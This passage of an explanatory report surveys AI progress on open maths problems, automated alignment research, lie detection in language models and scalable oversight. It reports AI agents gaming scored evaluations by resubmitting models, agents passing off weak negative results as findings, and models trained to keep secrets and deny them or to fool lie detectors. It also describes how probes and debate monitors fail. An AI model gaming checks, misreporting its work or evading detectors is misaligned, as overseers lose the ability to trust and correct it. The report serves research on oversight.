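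Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be found by searching through enough cases.

The increase was much smaller on a list of more obscure problems, those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of the problems went from "open" to "solved" on the list's website, or about 5.6 a month (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which has tracked the same database since, reports 171 problems marked as resolved in the twelve months from October 2025. That is about 14 a month, 2.6 times the earlier rate.

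Both Erdős counts are rough. Some of the 111 changes recorded solutions that were already years old, and the dates show when the database was updated. Willems's data also don't show whether AI helped, and they end on 17 October 2026, so they miss much of the autumn. The table assumes that about 640 Erdős problems were open throughout, as at the start of Willems's record.

| List | Period | Half-life implied |
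|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia conjectures | up to 2020 | 117 years |
| 100 most-discussed problems | 1992–2025 | more than 70 years |
| Erdős problems | January 2024–August 2025 | 6.7 years |
| Erdős problems | October 2025–September 2026 | 2.6 years |
| 100 most-discussed problems | six months to December 2026 | 11 months |

Even before the wave of AI results, the half-life of Erdős problems was less than a tenth as long as that of the most-discussed problems. In 2024, a forecaster could have taken either list as "the record of mathematics" and had a defensible base rate, but the two lists would have led to very different forecasts.

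### What happened to the other 3,600 problems

Counts of solved problems don't show how often AI tries and fails. When OpenAI published ten solutions in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave no figure for the problems it had spent money on but failed to solve. A list of famous failed forecasts has the same defect, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative. It contained 372 results that the company says "resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single AI agent with a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the model attempted about 4,000 problems.

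| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

So OpenAI published nothing from more than 90 percent of the attempts. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

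Counting the failed attempts also gives a more accurate cost per solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts cost $0.4 million to $4 million. That is $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution, which is still very cheap for a problem that mathematicians had left open.

If each attempt had the same 5.9 percent chance of success, about a dozen rounds would solve half the problems. It would probably take more, because the problems that remain are the ones the model has already failed to solve. The 11-month half-life in the earlier table may also be too short, since the problems solved in the first six months may have been the ones that suited AI best.

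The success rate also depends on who picks the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45 percent. The release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that language models had ranked as most important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which publishes the ranking, warns that it is not an expert consensus. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an attempt to fix this by having mathematicians choose a set of problems in advance, so that later success rates are measured against the same set.

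### Counting effort instead of years

The old rate failed because a year of mathematics in 2026 contained far more problem-solving than a year in the 1990s. A forecaster can try to correct for this by measuring the age of a problem in effort. If *H* is the amount of effort that gives an even chance of a solution, then after an amount *E* the chance that the problem is still open is

0.5^(*E*/*H*)

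Suppose 20 researchers work on a problem with a half-life of 33 years, the figure from the old AI problems. The half-life in researcher-years, *H*, is then 20 × 33 = 660. If AI agents add as much work as 180 more researchers, the half-life falls to 3.3 years, assuming no work is duplicated. If ten times the effort raises the rate of progress only by the square root of ten, the half-life is about ten years.

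A forecaster still has to choose a unit of effort. Davidson's trials based on research labour and on computing power are two options, but neither would have predicted what happened in mathematics. The number of mathematicians did not rise 70-fold in 2026. Computing power grew enormously between 1992 and 2025, yet the most-discussed problems were solved at a rate of less than one a year. The change was in how much mathematics could be done with an hour of computing, which both units treat as fixed.

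An alignment experiment from 2026 shows how much different measures of research time can diverge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 percent means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100 percent means it reaches its full ability.

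According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on four promising existing methods and reached 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97 percent in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The table is based on the assumption that the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic researchers paid participants in a later experiment. It excludes the two researchers' computing costs.

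| Clock | Two researchers | Nine agents | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per day | 3.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 times as fast |
| Points gained per hour of work | 0.21 | 0.09 | less than half as fast |
| Cost per point | $730 | $243 | a third of the cost |

The agents made less progress per hour than the researchers but still easily outperformed them, because nine agents could work around the clock for little money. Counting an agent-hour as equal to a researcher-hour would have been wrong by a factor of two here, and the factor would be different for another model or task.

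The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. If we count only usable methods, the agents may have made almost no progress on this problem, however time is measured.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

A larger experiment went better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

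For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results, but they never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

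A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. A geometric mean multiplies the shares together, so a method that closed 60, 40 and 0 percent of the gap would score zero, and agents had to make progress on every benchmark. The evaluation also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

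The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected high-scoring methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with relevant publications each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 per agent-hour, five agents working that long cost about $130 in model fees, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Luck also inflates the agents' result somewhat, since it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

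Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a developer's real work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent.

The experiment's monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

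They chose these failures because benchmarks can score them, and contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and finding out what a model really knows. The second is the harder half of checking truthfulness. Their results are therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up alignment research, but only weak evidence about either of these two problems.

### When nobody can write the scoring program

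Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no fixed score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was how to describe and control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model's input data has changed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

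The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering with almost no help, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

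Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later did. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Perhaps models can already judge research better than they can do it, in which case developers could use their judgments as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so these reviews don't show whether the reviewer can recognise a good one.

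These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten 28 safety researchers on the benchmark tasks. That contrast is the best support for what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of AI research miss this difference because they use tasks that a program can score.

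The weakest part of their claim is that the gap is growing, because two papers graded in one summer can show a gap but not a trend. The sample is tiny, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and both agents used a model that is no longer current, though Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures. Nine of 11 coauthors had also been too pessimistic about part of the task, expecting the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

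The best evidence against the chasm comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested whether AI agents need human guidance to choose what to try, an open-ended part of research. The agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the results were about the same.

But in each of these cases, people had decided beforehand what would count as success. The agents that failed had to work out for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Alignment researchers face that difficulty constantly, because they can't release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it misbehaves.

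### How much faster alignment research could go

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Developers trying to make a model more capable can measure its ability, adjust the training and measure again. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often get it systematically wrong.

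They expect agents to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model also tend to share blind spots. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time, but if the same flaw causes every miss, all three miss it 10 percent of the time. A thousand more studies with that flaw would add to the total research effort without making the conclusion more reliable.

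Physicists corrected similar mistakes by running more experiments, as they did when they abandoned the ether, the substance once thought to carry light. Alignment researchers may not get the chance, because a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Some experiments also take a long time to run. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. They warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and that in that case alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

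The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much sooner a problem can be solved. Suppose a problem would take ten years without AI, with six spent on experiments that a program can score and four on judging what the results mean. If agents do the experiments 50 times as fast, that part takes about six weeks, but the whole problem still takes just over four years if the judging is no faster.

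| Effect of AI on the judging | Time for judging | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 2.1 years | 4.7 times |
| No change | 4 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 times |
| Half as fast, because there are more results to check | 8 years | 8.1 years | 1.2 times |

The six-to-four split is invented, and nobody has measured such a split for a real alignment problem. But the overall speed-up in every row is far below 50, and further below the 70-fold jump in mathematics, where a program can do almost all of the checking.

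## How far has automated truthfulness checking come, and how fast?

Automated truthfulness checking includes fact-checking, which compares a statement with the world, and lie detection, which tries to establish whether a model is reporting what it believes. Researchers have worked on automated fact-checking since about 2015. By 2024, a program with a search engine could outperform paid raters. Yet in October 2026, about one in seven chatbot answers on how to vote was wrong or out of date. Researchers clearly defined the problem of lie detection in 2021. Detectors now work well when a model lies about something people can look up, but poorly when developers have trained it to keep a secret.

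A fact-check is usually enough when evidence is available. It helps little when a model reports that its own code is safe and nobody else has read it. An overseer would then want to know whether the model believes the report.

### How a program checks a claim

Most fact-checking programs work in three steps. Here is roughly how a program would handle a claim many American politicians used to make, that the United States had the highest corporate tax rate.

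1. **Pick out the claim.** Speeches are full of opinions and promises that nobody can check. ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington, learned to find checkable claims from about 20,000 debate sentences that paid workers had sorted. In a 2016 primary debate, more than 70 percent of the claims that professional fact-checkers chose were in the fifth of sentences it ranked highest, according to Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*. Random picks would have caught 20 percent.
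2. **Find evidence.** The simplest method is to look for an existing fact-check of the same claim, which works when politicians repeat themselves. Later programs search Wikipedia or the web.
3. **Judge the support.** The program compares the claim with the evidence. For the tax claim, the verdict may depend on whether "rate" means the rate in the law or the share of profits that companies actually pay.

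### What people expected in 2015 and 2017

Adair and Yang (2014) pointed out in *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* that professional fact-checkers needed hours to research each claim. A year later, Adair and the computer scientist Naeemul Hassan presented ClaimBuster and issued "a call to arms" to programmers and journalists (Poynter, 2015).

The goal was a program that would show verdicts on screen during a live speech, with no person involved. A 2015 report, *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking*, called this the Holy Grail and said it might stay "far beyond our reach for many, many years to come". In 2017, when his group at Duke University received $1.2 million for a two-year project, Adair was much more hopeful, saying AI "will soon make it possible to provide people with real-time information" about what is true. Both statements appear in Reporters' Lab's *New Tech & Check projects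 will provide pop-up fact-checking*.

Neither forecast gives a year, so neither has a slip ratio. The closest thing to a deadline is the length of the grant, and the project missed it. The Duke group did build a fully automatic program, Squash, but suspended work on it in 2021. Squash often matched a politician's words with the wrong fact-check, and there were too few fact-checks for it to draw on. Adair had expected the shortage, because the database held only about 10,000 articles when the project began.

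### From Wikipedia sentences to web search

Researchers meanwhile built tests that a program could score. Some test the checker, and others test whether a model's own answers are true.

| Year | Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FEVER | Label claims written from Wikipedia as supported, refuted or undecided, and find the evidence | 32% at release, 64% in a contest that year |
| 2021 | TruthfulQA | Answer 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions | 58% (people 94%) |
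| 2024 | AVeriTeC contest | Give a verdict, with evidence, on claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated | 63% |
| 2025 | FACTS | Answer factual questions from memory, web search, pictures and supplied documents | 69% |

FEVER had the same fault as some of the commonsense tests. In 2019 Tal Schuster and colleagues found that a program could get about 60 percent of the labels right from the claim alone, compared with 33 percent by guessing. It could do this because the people who wrote false claims had used phrases such as "did not" too often. More worryingly, TruthfulQA found that larger models of the time tended to be less truthful, as they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text.

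In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined the three steps in a grader called SAFE. A language model splits a long answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each and checks whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE's verdicts matched those of paid raters 72 percent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was correct on about 93 percent of the facts (72 + 0.76 × 28). It cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters.

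The raters were crowd workers, though, and most of the facts were the kind found in an encyclopedia. The AVeriTeC result is a better guide to the vague, disputed or only partly true claims that professional fact-checkers deal with. All these scores are at least a year old, so today's best models would probably do better.

### Why models state falsehoods

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods partly because some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

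Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a confidence level *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

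points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a confidence level of 75 percent, each error costs three points. OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
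| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

The o4-mini model does slightly better on the usual score, although it made almost three times as many errors. A developer who chose models by that score would favor those that confidently state falsehoods.

### Questions about voting

The 2026 American midterm elections provided a test outside the laboratory. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reports how seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, answered common search queries. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting procedures contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

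Innovating for the Public Good found a wrong or outdated fact in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four services averaged about 7 percent, assuming the sample had the same number of answers from each service. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Innovating for the Public Good said it got comparable results on the web version.

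Voting rules are among the easiest facts to check, because election offices publish them. Across the whole project, the services gave 1.57 million citations for about 152,000 answers, or about ten per answer, so their errors more likely came from choosing poorly among sources, some of them out of date, or misreading them than from a lack of sources. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that another review of 3,000 voter guides written by AI found error rates of up to 48 percent on basic information. A guide contains many facts, so it has more chances to include an error than a single answer does.

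### The diamond in the vault

The hardest form of lie detection is getting a model to tell its overseers what it knows about things they cannot see. This problem dates from December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published the report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a short version of the report's main example. A model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. Suppose a thief is going to take the diamond and hold a photograph of it in front of the cameras. To predict the picture correctly, the model probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. But the predicted picture shows a diamond, so the owner is satisfied.

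The owner could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer. Two very different ways of answering would fit all those cases:

- The model reports whether the diamond is there, as far as it knows.
- The model predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude, and says that.

The two methods give different answers only when a trick fools the people watching. Those people would then also give the wrong label, so training on their labels cannot favour the honest method and may favour the other. Giving people more time or AI help, such as a debate between models, makes them harder to fool, but better tricks would still cause the same problem.

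ARC wanted a training method that works even in the worst case. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for every method ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would answer badly "despite knowing better". It was unclear whether such situations arise in practice. In early 2022 ARC paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, but none was a full solution.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

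As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples of honest and dishonest answers, that turns these numbers into a score for how likely the model is to be lying.

Early results were encouraging. In 2024 Anthropic built a probe from questions as simple as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it predicted when models with planted bad behaviour were about to misbehave. Anthropic left open whether the probe would work on deception that arose naturally. The next year Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones.

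*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a mistake in the code that set the probe's threshold had inflated that figure. The corrected rate was 73.2 percent. The paper also tested detectors on models trained to keep a secret. One model had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny making that assumption. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms and explained why in its written reasoning, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

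The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two probes and a third method based on follow-up questions scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the secret was visible in that reasoning.

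A probe may also respond to something that merely tends to accompany lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

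In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]" is false but follows it. The table gives results for four of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3.

| What the probe learned from | True answers as the usual assistant, false ones in character | Both answers after the character's prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
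| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Stories in which a character has a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instructions demand a falsehood | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.03 means the probe rated the false answer higher 97 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with honesty because developers train models to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently pick out actual lies.

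Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table, which did well because they had designed its training examples to separate truth from obedience. They expect other confusions remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Detectors that read the conversation

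Another option is to give the conversation to a second model and ask whether it contains a lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that a large model did this almost perfectly with no special training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Training a smaller model raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, but it scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

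The labels in such experiments are doubtful. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model recheck which answers were lies, about a quarter of the labels changed. A model that gives in to a user may be unsure of the answer, and a model playing a press officer may not count as lying.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest. On the public test sets the leading team reached an AUROC of about 0.97 with access to the models' internals and 0.95 without it. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, has explained how its detector worked without that access:

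1. A small judge model reads the question with the suspect's reply covered up, and answers it from its own knowledge.
2. The judge rewrites the suspect's reply as a plain list of factual claims.
3. The judge decides whether any claim is false or misleading.

This is essentially a fact-checker. It caught the lies because the models lied about things the judge also knew. EleutherAI itself doubts that a weaker judge would be much use when a stronger model misrepresents new research or leaves out an awkward result. The owner of the diamond has the same problem, since the judge has no independent source of information about the thief.

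Even a good lie detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. EleutherAI's best version had a balanced accuracy of 0.89. If it flagged 89 percent of lies and cleared 89 percent of honest answers, and one answer in 100 was a lie, then out of 10,000 answers it would flag 89 of the 100 lies and 1,089 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only about 8 percent of the flagged answers would be lies.

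### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to make models more likely to admit things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address.

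Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it almost always admitted to one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases. Surprisingly, practice with school questions carried over to these very different tasks. But the secret goal was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had just read. A goal picked up during training might be much harder to report. The trained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

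Other attempts have had partial success. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarises an Anthropic study in which honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 percent. Censored Chinese models are a more natural test, because nobody built them for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that three leading models scored below 30 percent for honesty, and that fairly simple methods drew out much more of their knowledge.

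Using a lie detector during training is riskier, because a model could learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that either can happen, and that models became more honest when the detector caught most lies and the training kept them close to their original behaviour. The low scores on models trained to lie suggest that developers can't yet count on detectors to catch most lies.

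Honesty also doesn't seem to come automatically with ability. The larger models in *The MASK Benchmark* held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them.

### Start dates and finish lines

2015 is a reasonable start date for automated fact-checking because Hassan and Adair called on others to join the work that year, though some research is older. The clearest starting point for lie detection is ARC's December 2021 report.

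| Problem | What counts as done | Year | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Software finds most of the claims that fact-checkers would choose | 2016 | 1 |
| Fact-checking | A program outdoes paid raters on single facts | 2024 | 9 |
| Fact-checking | People can rely on the verdicts without checking them | not by December 2026 | more than 11 |
| Lie detection | A model admits to secret goals written in its instructions | 2025 | 4 |
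| Lie detection | A detector ranks lies about checkable facts almost perfectly | 2026 | 5 |
| Lie detection | A detector reliably catches models trained to hide what they believe | not by December 2026 | about 5 |
| Lie detection | A method works in ARC's worst case | not by December 2026 | about 5 |

The test date for fact-checking is 2024 if crowd workers count as skilled people, but there is no test date yet if the standard is matching professional fact-checkers. The use date hasn't arrived under either standard, as the voting answers show.

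Lie detection doesn't fit the usual definition of a test date, because there are no human experts at reading a model's beliefs for a detector to match. Success has to be defined by an error rate instead. Cooney and colleagues suggest being able to say, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider this far out of reach for current methods and think detectors could more plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools.

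That error rate is hard to measure. To test a detector, researchers need models that they know are lying, which requires some other way to find out what the models believe. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits every test to lies that somebody can already detect. A detector could therefore pass all the available tests and still miss the lies people most need it to catch.

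## How far has scalable oversight come, and what dates were set for it?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the problem of scalable oversight in 2016. Ten years later, researchers have methods that help weaker judges with questions about stories, code and mathematics, but little that helps on hard tasks without checkable answers. OpenAI set the field's best-known deadline in July 2023, when it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later.

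### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with a robot that cleans an office. Its developers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on that check might sweep the mess under a rug.

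"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gave a more exact version of the scalable oversight problem, based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, but researchers score it on all of them. As a first experiment, the paper suggested showing the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts and checking whether the program learned almost as fast as it would with every reward shown. It set no date for solving the problem.

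The 2022 definition also covers work that people would misjudge however long they looked at it. Such work is hard to study because nobody can say whether the overseer judged it correctly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) therefore used questions that specialists could answer but that ordinary people and the AI models of the day could not. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

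### Five methods

Suppose a model has written a long computer program, and an engineer has to decide whether it is safe to run.

The simplest aid is an AI-written critique, in which a second model lists suspicious passages so that the engineer can check those instead of the whole program. Studies cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques also listed flaws that weren't there. Larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to critique.

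Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. One model argues that the program is safe and another that it is not, and they answer each other's points over several rounds. The engineer, or a weaker model standing in for the engineer, picks a winner, which training rewards. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, since the opponent has to find only one dangerous line and the engineer can check that line alone.

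A dishonest debater might get around this with an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find its mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes different rules to prevent such arguments, but the case for those rules is mathematical and rests on assumptions about the arguments used in a debate.

Iterated amplification, also from 2018, builds up to hard questions from easier ones:

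1. The engineer splits "Is this program safe?" into smaller questions, such as which files each part can change.
2. Copies of a model answer the smaller questions, and the engineer combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train the model to reach the same verdict directly, without the engineer.
4. The engineer uses copies of the improved model to tackle a harder question, and the process repeats.

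This works only if the question can be split up and small errors don't accumulate from one round to the next.

Recursive reward modelling builds on a common training method in which people rate a model's work and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Developers then use the predictions as the reward when training the first model. In the recursive version, people rate difficult work with help from assistants trained the same way on easier work. An engineer rating code, for example, might have one assistant that explains the code and another that looks for security holes. The model trained on these ratings can then help people rate still harder work.

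In weak-to-strong training, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave to AI agents, a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels, and the judge gets no help. The strong model may already know enough about the task to work out what the labels are meant to show, instead of copying the mistakes.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of weak-to-strong training is the performance gap recovered:

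(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the floor is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a strong model that scores 75 percent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 75 percent of the gap.

In the best-known test, published by OpenAI in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 (2019) to label training examples for GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 did better on language tasks than the model that labeled its examples. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, the generation before it. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

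Predicting preferences is still difficult. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better than people at this task, but they worked with small models. With those models, one of the agents' methods recovered 78 percent of the gap. When the researchers tried it with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of getting the large model's opinions was too crude, so the method itself may not be the problem.

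### Debates about a hidden passage

A debate experiment needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and the easiest way to arrange this is to hide the evidence from the judge. The debaters read a story of several thousand words, while the judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers. Each debater argues for one answer and can show the judge quotations from the story.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges. Longer debates did better in two later studies. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and compared judges who read a debate with judges who had neither a debate nor the story the questions were about.

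| Study | Debaters | Judges | Right with debate | Right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 60% (no help) |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Weaker language models | 76% | 48% (no help) |

These gains are large, but they probably overstate how much debate would help the engineer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy in Michael's experiment came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote what the adviser left out. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the story themselves, and the engineer already has the whole program but needs help understanding it.

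### Debates with the evidence in view

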